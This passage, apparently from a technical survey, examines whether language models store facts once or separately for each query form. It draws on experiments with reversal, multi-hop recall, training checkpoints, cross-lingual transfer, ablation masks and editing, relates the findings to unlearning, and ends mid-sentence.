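Results from Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, separate these explanations. They trained six chat models on invented celebrities, introducing some with the name first and others with the description first. Then they gave the models the description and asked for the name, once as an open question and once with four options. The table gives the range of scores across the models.

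| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

After training on text that gave the description before the name, the models could name the person when asked an open question but couldn't pick the same name from a list of four options, where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name at least 70 percent of the time. The models apparently start from the names in the options, which works only if they have learned to recall a description from a name.

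The success that Calderon and colleagues report on reversed multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence for a shared store. Testing unlearning with multiple-choice questions alone is also risky, because a model can fail them and still give the answer when simply asked for it.

A model's answers to yes-or-no questions can also conflict with its answers to open ones. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts and then trained them on unrelated material. The models lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to confirm them. When the researchers instead trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new.

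Separate stores for producing and confirming an answer would explain this, but a single store could too. If the memory returns a mixture such as 0.7 × new answer + 0.3 × old answer, an open question produces only the new answer, but the weaker trace of the old one may be enough for a yes to a yes-or-no question about it. If a model still recognizes a fact, that is good evidence that something of the fact remains, but not that it is stored in a separate copy.

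### Facts needed partway through an inference

A model can also recall a fact easily but fail to use it as a step toward another answer. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on single facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models recalled 97 to nearly 100 percent of these facts. They were then asked questions that required combining two of them, such as "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" To answer this, a model has to connect the fact that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryo with the fact that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. Without help, the models answered only 5 to 18 percent of such questions correctly.

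Dai, Rao and colleagues patched each question with its own activations by copying the hidden state at the entity the question names, here "embryo", from one layer into another. With the most effective layers, accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 12.4 to 50.4 percent. Patching in a state from an unrelated fact gave 19.4 percent, and asking the model to reason step by step gave 39 percent. Since the patch adds no information from outside the question, they conclude that the problem is routing rather than storage.

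That conclusion fits some of the failures. The figures are upper limits because the researchers chose the layers that worked best. Even so, every model got at least 46 percent of the questions wrong.

The useful states came from both early and late layers, and they worked when moved into the middle ones. A natural explanation for the late states is that a transformer goes through its layers only once, so if it arrives at IGFBP3 late, the middle layers that could look up the drug have already run. Moving the state back lets those layers use it. The early states need a different explanation. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so information from one stored record can be present in many layers. Finding usable information in both early and late layers therefore doesn't mean that the model has interchangeable copies of the fact.

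Dai, Rao and colleagues also trained models to make the middle-layer state at the entity resemble the later one, using only the original single facts. This nearly doubled accuracy on combined questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20 percent in two Llama models. The training may have made an existing record easier to reach, but it changed the weights up to the middle layer, so it may also have stored the fact a second time, earlier in the model.

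Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call facts *inert* if a model can recall them but can't build on them in a given task, and *active* if it can. To measure the difference, they made up new facts that depend on old ones. For example, they assigned an animal to each continent without telling the model, then trained it on the statement that the emblem of Paris is a crab in a novel. Then they asked for the emblem of Munich. A model that uses the fact that both cities are in Europe should answer "crab" again.

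They did this for 70 relations in 11 models. Before the fine-tuning, they also trained a linear classifier to read the original answer, such as the continent, from the hidden state at the subject's name. The classifier's performance on a relation strongly predicted how well the new facts carried over, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The model's own recall of the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The classifier's performance remained a good predictor after they accounted for recall, the number of subjects and answers, and how common the subjects are in training text.

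In the three-step account of recall by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, active facts would be those that early layers make easy to read at the subject's name, where many routes could use them. A model may retrieve an inert fact in a way that works for the usual question but leaves little at the name for other routes to use.

The finding is a correlation across whole relations, and learning a new emblem is a different task from answering another question about the continent. Still, it suggests that the two explanations may apply to different facts within the same model, because some facts may be closer to a shared representation than others that the model recalls just as well.

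## Watching facts become available during training

A model learns facts gradually, so researchers can also test the two explanations by recording when each fact becomes available. If the model uses one stored record for every query form, a fact that becomes available in one form should become available at the same time in every other form the model can already handle. Checking this requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Most developers keep their checkpoints private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes those of its OLMo models, so much of the evidence comes from OLMo.

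### The prediction as an inequality

For a fact f and a query form t, Elhelo and colleagues predict that

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other forms), E(t))

Here E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact f in form t, and E(f, other forms) is the first at which it reliably gives f in any other form. E(t) is the first checkpoint at which the model can handle form t, meaning that it reliably gives at least a quarter of all the tested facts in that form.

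OLMo-3-7B, for example, could handle sentence completion from about step 70,000 of its training and multiple choice from about step 99,000. Suppose it first completed "The capital city of France is" correctly at step 70,000. The prediction is that it will also pick Paris in a multiple-choice question by about step 99,000. If it first picks Paris at step 300,000, the prediction fails for this fact, because for about 200,000 steps the model could complete the sentence and answer multiple-choice questions about other facts, but not about this one.

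Only violations of the prediction are informative, because a model with two separate copies of a fact would also satisfy the prediction if it happened to learn both at about the same time.

### Half the facts were late

Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, most of them about 14,000 steps apart. The facts covered capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. Each fact had ten wordings in each of six query forms. The model counted as giving a fact reliably if the probability of the right answer, averaged over the wordings, was above 0.6 after this correction for guessing:

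(p − chance) / (1 − chance)

p itself has to be above 0.6 for an open question, 0.7 for a question with four options, and 0.8 for a true-or-false question.

The facts and forms make 1,380 pairs. Elhelo and colleagues dropped 174 because the fact had first appeared in that very form, so there was no earlier form to compare it with. They dropped another 175 that had violated the prediction, because by the predicted checkpoint the model no longer gave the fact in any other form or could no longer handle the form being tested. Of the remaining 1,031 pairs, 47.9 percent violated the prediction. In the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, 50.3 percent did.

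| Query form | Model can handle it from | Facts available on time |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Picking the wrong answer out of two | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | last stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

The form in which a fact first appeared also mattered. Once the model could give a fact by completing a sentence, the fact appeared on time in each of the other forms in 62 to 94 percent of cases. Once the model could pick the answer in one of the two multiple-choice forms, the fact appeared on time in only 3 to 42 percent of cases, excluding true-or-false questions.

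This asymmetry is easy to explain without separate copies, because recognizing an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. The wrong options were random answers to other questions of the same kind. The options for one question about France's capital were Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia, so a model with only a vague association between France and Paris can answer correctly.

### Other explanations for the delays

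The threshold makes little difference in the smaller model, where the violation rate is 50.9 percent with a threshold of 0.4 and 49.2 percent with 0.8. In the larger model, the rates are 44.7 and 33.5 percent, respectively. The strict threshold leaves only about two-thirds as many pairs to test, so the rates measured with it are less certain.

Any threshold on probability can still date a fact too late. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), an earlier OLMo model learned between steps 80,000 and 100,000 to answer multiple-choice questions about colors. It soon ranked the right letter first, but needed much more training before it gave that letter a high probability. Completion has a similar problem, because "The capital city of France is" can also continue with "a" or "known", which takes probability away from "Paris". This may partly explain why completion has the lowest score in the table.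 The inequality also treats a fact that arrives one checkpoint late the same as one that never arrives.

The competence condition, E(t), rules out the simplest alternative, that the model hasn't yet learned the form. Without it, nearly every fact would count as late for true-or-false questions. It also excludes the kind of access failure that Jang and colleagues produced, because their unpracticed model failed the list form for almost every fact and so wouldn't meet the condition. But the condition is loose, since a quarter of the 230 facts, or 58, is enough to meet it, and 92 of the facts are about capitals and official languages. A model could therefore meet the condition for multiple choice and still be unable to use that form for musicians.

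A more serious difficulty is that a single record can be weak or strong. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer are simply the strength of the stored fact plus the ease of the query form. Let a strong fact have strength 5 and a weak one 1, and let an easy form have ease 0 and a hard one −3. The probabilities of a right answer are then:

| | Easy form | Hard form |
|---|---|---|
| Strong fact | 99.3% | 88.1% |
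| Weak fact | 73.1% | 11.9% |

If at least a quarter of the facts are strong, the model counts as able to handle the hard form. The weak fact then violates the prediction, even though the model stores it only once. The violations are therefore evidence against a single record that is either fully present or absent, but not against one that gradually gets stronger.

Elhelo and colleagues have a second test that allows for differences in strength. It is an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in the model's scores into parts:

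log-probability of the right answer = average + fact + form + interaction + wording

The fact and form terms account for some facts and some forms being easier than others. If nothing else mattered, the interaction would be zero, but it was clearly above zero at every checkpoint. In the final model it explained 23 percent of the variance, compared with 35 percent for the fact, 3 percent for the form and 39 percent for the wording. Excluding wording, more than a third of the variation depended on the particular combination of fact and form.

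The interaction was much smaller when the model was first learning to handle most of the forms. It rose from about 4 percent early in pretraining to 10 percent at the end of the main stage. Most of the remaining increase came during later training, which includes teaching the model to follow instructions.

This test depends on the scale of measurement, too. In the example above, strength and ease add up, so there is no interaction in the log-odds. But moving from the easy form to the hard one lowers the strong fact's log-probability by 0.12 and the weak fact's by 1.81, because a probability near 100 percent has little room to change. An analysis of variance on log-probabilities would show an interaction even though each fact has one record. A change in the order of the facts between forms would be better evidence. If a model gives King's birth year more readily than Agatha Christie's in open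 questions, but less readily in multiple choice, a single strength for each fact cannot explain both results.

### Varied text in pretraining

The OLMo results don't show why a fact would become available later in some forms than in others, since nobody controlled how often the training text presented it in each form. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had already studied a simpler case in which they wrote all the text. They invented 100,000 people with six facts each, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained small models from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half.

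When trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, a model learned to continue the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. When trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6 percent correctly.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen only one version, a classifier could hardly read the employer until the word just before it. That model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, so a question that gave only the name didn't retrieve it. In the model trained on varied versions, classifiers could read nearly all six facts right after the name.

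In the toy memory, a biography whose text never changes produces a key that depends on the whole text, so a question that contains only the name matches that key poorly. When the text varies, the name dominates the key because it is the most reliable cue, and other requests that contain the name have similar keys. Whether query forms share a record may therefore depend at least as much on how the training text presents a fact as on the design of the model.

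Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixing the questions about the first half of the people into the original training. The model then correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the second half, even when it had seen only one biography of each person. It first learned to answer questions about the first half, then to continue biographies of the second half, and finally to answer questions about the second half. This order seems to violate the prediction, although the model may at first have been memorizing the questions it saw.

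A much smaller experiment suggests that the failure lies in how training proceeds. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) placed 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens, in ten kinds of surrounding text. In some setups, a model trained on each fact in only one or two kinds of text never learned to recall it in the others, however long they trained it. But when they gave such a model the input and output token vectors from a model trained on more variety, the rest of the model could learn a general solution from the same narrow data.

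### The same text in several vocabularies

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, built an extreme case in which nothing in the text hints that two presentations are the same. Their vocabulary has V = 16,384 tokens. To create c presentations of English, they gave every token c different numbers:

token t in presentation j = jV + t, with j from 0 to c − 1

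If "apple" is token 500 in the first presentation, it is token 16,884 in the second. The presentations have identical grammar and content, but at the start of training the model has no information about which tokens correspond.

They trained models of 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters on roughly 131 billion tokens of web text, divided equally among the presentations. A model with 41.9 million parameters and eight presentations took 5.0 times as many steps to reach a given prediction error as one with a single presentation. If it had needed the full amount of text in each presentation, the factor would have been 8. The lower factor may come from some sharing between presentations, or from each example counting for more when the model sees less text per step.

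Even with more training, the error settled at a higher level the more presentations there were. This suggests that the models were using part of their limited capacity to learn the same things again. The pattern also held at about a billion parameters.

A model can nevertheless share everything across presentations without performing worse, but training from an ordinary random start didn't produce one. When Howe and Wingate gave corresponding tokens identical vectors at the start and then let training change them freely, the model did as well as one with a single presentation. They also took a finished single-presentation model and copied its token vectors for the new presentations, and it returned to its original level after 2 percent more training.

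Showing the models which texts matched did not help much either. When some of the data gave the same passage in two presentations, the models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly. With two presentations, they still showed the full penalty. With eight, the penalty fell, but in the billion-parameter model this happened only when half of the data were translations. A model can thus convert between two forms without using one representation for both.

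Their experiment with facts is closer to the leakage problem. They gave models with 35 million parameters facts about 15,000 invented people, in biographies, in questions with answers, or in both. They chose the number of people to strain the models' capacity. The table shows how often the models could supply a fact in a biography.

| Training | Correct in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
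| Biographies and questions, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Biographies and questions, one vocabulary | 18.8% |

Both models that had seen questions answered them almost perfectly. If the two forms had used one record, adding questions about the same facts should have barely affected the models' ability to complete the biographies. Instead, the models lost much of that ability, which is good evidence against a shared record in these models. It doesn't show that they held two copies of each fact, because for most people in the biographies, the model with one vocabulary seems to have had only a version it could use to answer questions. More surprisingly, this model did worse than the one with separate vocabularies, which couldn't share anything. Howe and Wingate attribute this to interference between the formats. The extra capacity from the second set of token vectors may also have helped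 the other model.

Howe and Wingate's results conflict less with Allen-Zhu and Li's than they seem to. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether questions about some people help a model answer questions about others, and they used a larger model. Howe and Wingate asked about everyone, and their model lacked the capacity to store all the facts.

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and Howe and Wingate say that the effect might disappear with scale. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, went up to 7 billion parameters. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text of bilingual models, each between 0 and 1,000 times per language, and fitted this equation:

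accuracy in language A = α + β_A × (mentions in A) + β_B × (mentions in B)

The ratio β_B / β_A measures how much a mention of a fact in the other language improves answers, relative to a mention in the same language. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, the ratio was 0.9 percent, so about 110 Arabic mentions improved the English answers as much as one English mention. At 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9 percent. For two copies of English with separate token IDs, it was effectively zero at both sizes.

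They also made corresponding tokens share part of their vectors. At 20 percent overlap, a mention in the other copy was worth 8.6 percent, and at 50 percent it was worth 82.7 percent. In the toy memory, carryover is proportional to the overlap between keys. In a real model, training seems to magnify the initial overlap, and a moderate difference at the start can determine whether the model ends up close to having one store or two.

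Scale helped a little with real languages, but the largest current models are far bigger than the ones tested, so these experiments don't show how they behave. Separate token numbers are also a worst case. An open question and a multiple-choice question in English use the same tokens, so training should connect them more easily.

### When languages come to share a representation

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, looked for the point in training at which sharing between languages succeeds or fails. They trained models of about 2 million parameters on facts about invented people, such as where and when they were born, in two artificial languages. Each language was a set of sentence templates, and names, cities and years were written the same way in both. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy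 in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

Early in training, some models went through a phase in which hidden states for sentences in the same language were more alike than those for the same fact in both languages. These models later transferred facts poorly. To measure this, Blum and colleagues divided the average similarity of a fact's states across languages by their similarity within one language. The correlation between this score and accuracy in the other language was 0.97.

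Two properties of the training data determined whether a model transferred facts between languages. One was how much the language revealed about the answer, as when texts in Spanish mention Spanish cities more often. When Blum and colleagues added facts that evened out these frequencies, transfer improved, even though the new facts didn't appear in both languages. The other was how easily the model could recognize the language. Splitting the text into single characters made this harder and improved transfer, but writing one language in capitals undid part of the gain. Ten times as many facts, or ten times as much training, made no difference. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, so a single model may share some kinds of fact between languages and store others separately for each.

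The same reasoning might apply to query forms. A multiple-choice question is easy to recognize, and its form reveals that the answer is a letter, so a model would probably separate it early from ordinary text. Blum and colleagues didn't test this, and their languages don't differ in grammar as real languages do and lack most of a real language's vocabulary.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the checkpoints of an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. The best predictor of whether the model knew a fact in a language was the number of training documents in that language that mentioned the fact's subject and object together. Across the languages, the correlation between the logarithm of this number and the chance of a right answer was 0.93. If the model used one record of each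 fact for all languages, the many English documents should have made up for a lack of Catalan or Greek ones much more often.

There were exceptions, such as 330 facts that the model knew in Russian but that seemed too rare for it to have learned from Russian text. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, much of it early in training. But many involved relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, which a model can often guess. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) applied stricter controls to an English model trained further on Persian. It found that very little transfer remained once every mention of a fact's subject was removed from the Persian text and the wrong options were made hard to reject.

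Similar hidden states don't guarantee transfer either. Liu and colleagues found that a model's hidden states for rare facts it never learned in a language still became more similar to those for the English versions during training. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 one-billion-parameter models that split text into tokens in different ways. Dividing the vocabulary more fairly among languages made the hidden states of translated sentences similar in earlier layers, but hardly changed how much training on one language helped the model predict text in the other.

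Languages do share representations of words, however, and *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) found that these arise early in pretraining. The researchers averaged a model's hidden states while it translated the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages. They then patched the average into a request to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The patch could make the model produce "moulin", the French word for "mill". They repeated such swaps at 26 checkpoints to see when the shared representations appeared. A model could therefore have one representation of Stephen King for all languages and still have to learn separately in each language that he was born in 1947.

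## Finding which parts of the model each query form depends on

Researchers can also look for separate copies in a finished model, without any checkpoints. They ask for the same fact in several ways, find the parts of the model that each answer depends on, and compare them. Parts that only one query form depends on may hold a separate copy of the fact or may just be part of that form's route to a single store, and working out which is harder than finding the parts.

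### Neurons that change with the wording

Chen and colleagues made a narrower comparison, between different wordings of the same fill-in sentence. The earlier search for knowledge neurons by Dai, Dong and colleagues had kept only the neurons that many wordings shared. Chen and colleagues kept the full set for each wording and measured how much the sets had in common:

consistency = neurons found for two or more wordings / neurons found for any wording

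Suppose three wordings of the question about Stephen King's birth year lead to the neuron sets {A, B, C}, {B, D, E} and {F, G, H}. Only one of the eight neurons, B, appears in more than one set, so the consistency is 1/8, or 0.125. Chen and colleagues would still count this fact as consistent, because their threshold is 0.1.

They applied the score to about 27,600 facts, using three related methods of finding neurons. The share of facts that fell below the threshold with all three methods was 77 percent in LLaMA3-8B, 55 percent in LLaMA2-7B and 42 percent in GPT-2. These percentages depend on how the methods select neurons. A neuron that scores just above the cutoff for one wording and just below it for another counts as unshared, even if it contributes almost equally to both answers.

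To find out whether the differences matter, Chen and colleagues set the selected neurons' weights to zero and retested the model. The table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Failures on original wording | Failures on other wordings | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
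| Consistent | Those for one wording | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for any wording | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those with steady scores across wordings | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

After losing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, the model failed only 4 percent of the other wordings, compared with 30 percent for consistent facts. We would expect this if the wordings used different neurons. But the model still answered the original wording about two-thirds of the time, so in most cases the erased neurons weren't essential even to the wording used to find them.

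Neurons may be a poor unit for this purpose, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated facts. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, instead used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set. In Gemma-2 models, switching off the directions most active for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer about 1.9 times as much as switching off neurons did.

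Erasing the neurons for every wording at once doubled perplexity and changed the model's answers to half of the unrelated questions. The model failed on only 40 percent of the other wordings of the target fact, so general damage could account for all of that forgetting.

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with fully separate copies. For that row, Chen and colleagues chose neurons whose scores were high on average and varied little between wordings. Erasing these neurons made the model fail on 30 percent of the other wordings and did little damage elsewhere. So even the facts they count as inconsistent seem to have some neurons that several wordings share, and the low consistency scores probably exaggerate how separate the copies are.

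### Searching for parts that serve only one form

Elhelo and colleagues compared query forms that differ much more, such as open questions, multiple choice and steps in a longer inference. For each fact and form, they trained a mask, which consists of an on/off switch for every attention head and every MLP neuron in the model. Training adjusts the switches to make this loss as small as possible:

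loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × sparsity

The first three terms put numbers on the conditions that Elhelo and colleagues set for a separate copy. With p as the probability of the right answer, the four terms are:

- Necessity is (p with the selected parts off − chance)². Chance is 0 for an open question, 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for two.
- Sufficiency is (p after patching − normal p)², where the patched prompt has placeholder letters instead of the subject's name.
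- Specificity adds up similar squared differences for other facts in the same form and for the same fact in other forms. In those cases, switching the parts off should change nothing, and patching them in should restore nothing.
- Sparsity is the share of heads plus the share of neurons that the mask selects, so training favors small sets.

A made-up case shows how the terms can conflict. Suppose one set of parts lowers p from 0.95 to 0.10 on the open question and from 0.95 to 0.65 on the true-or-false question. The necessity term is then 0.01 and the specificity term 0.09, for a total of 0.10. Another set lowers p only to 0.25 on the open question but leaves it at 0.95 on the true-or-false question, for a total of 0.0625. Training will select the second set because its total is lower, although the first does more to remove the fact.

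After training, Elhelo and colleagues tested each mask on wordings and on other facts that they had kept out of the training. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the form. Accuracy on the same fact in other forms, and on other facts in the same form, changed by at most 8 percent. Patching recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy that the model had lost to the placeholders. (A figure above 100 means that the patched model did slightly better than the normal one.)

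A similar pattern appeared in three models and five sets of facts, and also in the larger Gemma-2-27B, which was tested on two of the sets. The separation wasn't perfect in Gemma-2-27B, where inserting the parts found for fill-in-the-blank prompts also recovered 45 percent of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages.

The masks take about five hours of GPU time per fact, so the experiments on the three main models cover only 437 target facts in total. Elhelo and colleagues also included only facts that a model could already give reliably in every form. Such well-known facts probably appeared in many kinds of training text, which would give a model more opportunity to store them several times. The results may therefore apply less to an obscure personal detail that someone wants removed.

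### Which forms are easiest to separate

Some query forms had more distinct parts than others. Elhelo and colleagues measure this with an entanglement score, where 0 means that switching off the parts removes the target completely and affects nothing else:

entanglement = [(1 − drop on the target) + change in other facts + change in other forms] / 3

If accuracy on the target falls by 80 percent, while other facts change by 4 percent and other forms by 6 percent, the score is (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.10. The averages over all three main models were:

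| Query form | Entanglement |
|---|---|
| Step in a longer inference | 0.09 |
| Open question | 0.12 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.13 |
| Multiple choice | 0.15 |
| Picking the wrong answer out of two | 0.24 |
| True or false | 0.25 |

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that forms in which the model must produce the answer rely on parts that are more separate than forms in which it only has to recognize the answer. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that forms share parts. A mask that removed a quarter of the accuracy on its own target and damaged nothing else would also score (0.75 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.25. True-or-false questions might score high because a model can answer them from weak or scattered traces of a fact, which a small set of parts won't capture.

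The ranking also fits poorly with the same researchers' training results. If recognition forms shared more storage with other forms, a fact that first appeared in multiple choice should have spread easily to the others, but such facts usually reached them late. This may be because recognizing an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. If so, at least one of the two measurements reflects how demanding a form is as well as where the model stores the fact.

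### Ablation when the model reasons first

Elhelo and colleagues suspected that reasoning before answering helps recall partly because it lets a model use parts that other query forms depend on. To test this, they repeated the ablations while the model reasoned for up to 200 tokens. The table shows how much Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell on questions about which country a landmark is in.

| Parts switched off | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
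|---|---|---|
| Those for the form being tested | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for another form | at most 8% | 11–31% |

For each fact, the second row uses the other form whose parts did the most damage. Reasoning thus made the model depend less on the parts for the form in which it had to answer and more on parts for other forms. The other models and sets of facts gave similar results.

This makes sense because, before choosing a letter in a multiple-choice question, the model may write that the Kharga Oasis is in Egypt, which is much like answering an open question. It would then need the parts of the model used for open questions, whether those parts hold a second copy of the fact or are another route to a single copy. The experiment supports the claim that reasoning uses parts that other query forms depend on, but it can't show whether those parts contain their own copy of the fact.

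Some of the effect may have other causes. An ablation affects every token the model writes, so a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error in 200 tokens than in one. Reasoning can also help by bringing up related facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) added to each question the related facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while reasoning. The model then did considerably better than with dummy text in their place, even when it answered without reasoning. Such reminders could help a model retrieve a fact even if it is stored only once.

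Whatever the mechanism, a developer who tests unlearning should let the model reason before it answers, because a model that no longer gives a fact directly in response to one form of a question may still write it down while reasoning.

### Separate parts without separate copies

Elhelo and colleagues infer that models store facts at least partly by query form. This inference is open to doubt because the search penalizes any effect on other forms. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, such a search may find a separable set even if the model normally relies on shared parts as well. Testing on new wordings shows that the sets aren't accidents of the training prompts, but it doesn't show that they are the main place where the model stores the fact.

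In the main experiment, Elhelo and colleagues kept the sets from overlapping by barring each mask from using parts that an earlier mask for the same fact had selected. When they dropped this rule, the results were similar, and the neurons shared by two forms still made up on average only 5 percent of all the neurons selected for either form. At that rate, two sets of 100 neurons would share about ten, whereas random sets of the same size from the same layers would share about one.

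This is good evidence that the rule wasn't responsible for the separation, but the specificity term still applied, so a neuron that two forms both need raises the loss when either mask selects it. A fairer test would add a search with the opposite reward, for parts whose removal deletes the fact from every form at once. The neurons that Yona, Barzilay and colleagues found for particular people and places would be natural candidates. If both searches succeeded, the model would have both form-specific and shared parts, and the masks alone would underrepresent the shared ones.

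A model might also store each fact once, with the masks selecting parts used later in retrieving it. Elhelo and colleagues reply that the specificity results rule out both a single store and parts that handle one query form for every fact, so the selected parts must depend on the fact and the form together. In their view, such a part already encodes which fact it serves, so it doesn't matter whether we call it storage or readout.

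A developer who wants to remove a fact needs to know whether the neurons a query depends on store the fact or only respond after it has been retrieved. Suppose a model retrieves "Paris" from a single store, and certain neurons later in the route respond only when the retrieved word is "Paris" and the prompt is an open question. Switching these neurons off would remove the answer to the open question. Patching in their recorded activations would restore it, even if the store had been deleted after the recording, because the activations already carry the retrieved word. But these neurons don't store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so switching them off leaves the store intact for other routes to use.

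The experiments don't establish that the masks select neurons of this kind. Comparing facts that share an answer would help check this. If the parts for Cuba's official language also matter for that of Honduras, they probably depend on the answer "Spanish" and not on Cuba. The published averages could hide such an effect. When one of twenty other facts shares the answer, losing it completely changes the average by only 5 percent, which is within the 8 percent that Elhelo and colleagues observed.

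A set of parts can also be necessary for recalling a fact without being a whole copy of it. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models recall a fact by adding up several independent contributions, all of which favor the right answer. Suppose three parts each add 2 points to the right answer's score, and the next-best answer has 5. The right answer wins with 6 points, but removing any one part leaves it with 4, so it loses. Ablating the parts one at a time would therefore make each look like the place where the model stores the fact.

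The patching test partly guards against this mistake, since a part that contributes only a third of the score shouldn't restore the answer on its own. But a prompt with placeholders still includes the request for an official language or a capital, so the inserted activations don't have to supply everything needed to produce the answer. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parts may contribute in ways their masks miss.

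### Several paths to one answer

If a model has a backup for the parts that a researcher switches off, she may see no effect and wrongly conclude that they don't matter. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for such backups within a single wording, using 2,000 prompts for each of two models. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they proceeded as follows:

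1. They looked for the earliest layer at which the model has finished processing the name. To test a layer, they copied its hidden state at "Angela Merkel" into all higher layers and checked whether the model still answered "German".
2. They then tried to skip layers below that point. They passed the state directly from one chosen layer to the next and filled the skipped layers with states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the answer was no longer "German", they had skipped too much.
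3. They repeated the search without the upper limit, so that the path could continue into higher layers.

The first step ended on average at about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The shortened paths still had about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, so no single layer retrieved the fact. In the third step, the researchers found a different path for 80.1 percent of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much higher, at about layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For roughly a third of the facts, the researchers could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

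If two paths that answer the same question are copies of a fact, they look more like interchangeable copies than copies for different query forms. But they may not be copies. Hochman and colleagues count two paths as different unless they are identical, so both may pass through a layer that holds the only record of the fact. A layer may also be on a path because it transforms the state into a form later layers can use.

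It is also unclear whether a model ever uses the longer path by itself. Hochman and colleagues say it may be a leftover from training. When they replaced the Bill Gates states with repeats of the Merkel state, the alternatives ended three to four layers higher, so their position depends partly on the method. Even an unused path could matter after unlearning, because if unlearning disables the path the model normally takes, a little retraining might bring the other into use.

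### Whether finding a fact helps to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where tracing locates it. For each of 652 facts in GPT-J, the researchers ran causal tracing to see which layers carried the information. They then wrote a false answer into one layer at a time, using the editing method that Meng and colleagues had based on such tracing.

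The strength of a fact's tracing effect was almost unrelated to how well the fact could be edited. In layer 6, where the method normally makes its edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

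The first of those percentages is probably so high because the last layer is a bad place to edit. Edits succeeded almost completely in every other layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, although there was much more left to explain.

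Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. The addition rule for hidden states shows how. Suppose layer 15 adds the vector v, which leads to "1947". A researcher can edit layer 6 so that it adds v′ − v, where v′ leads to "1950". The sum is then

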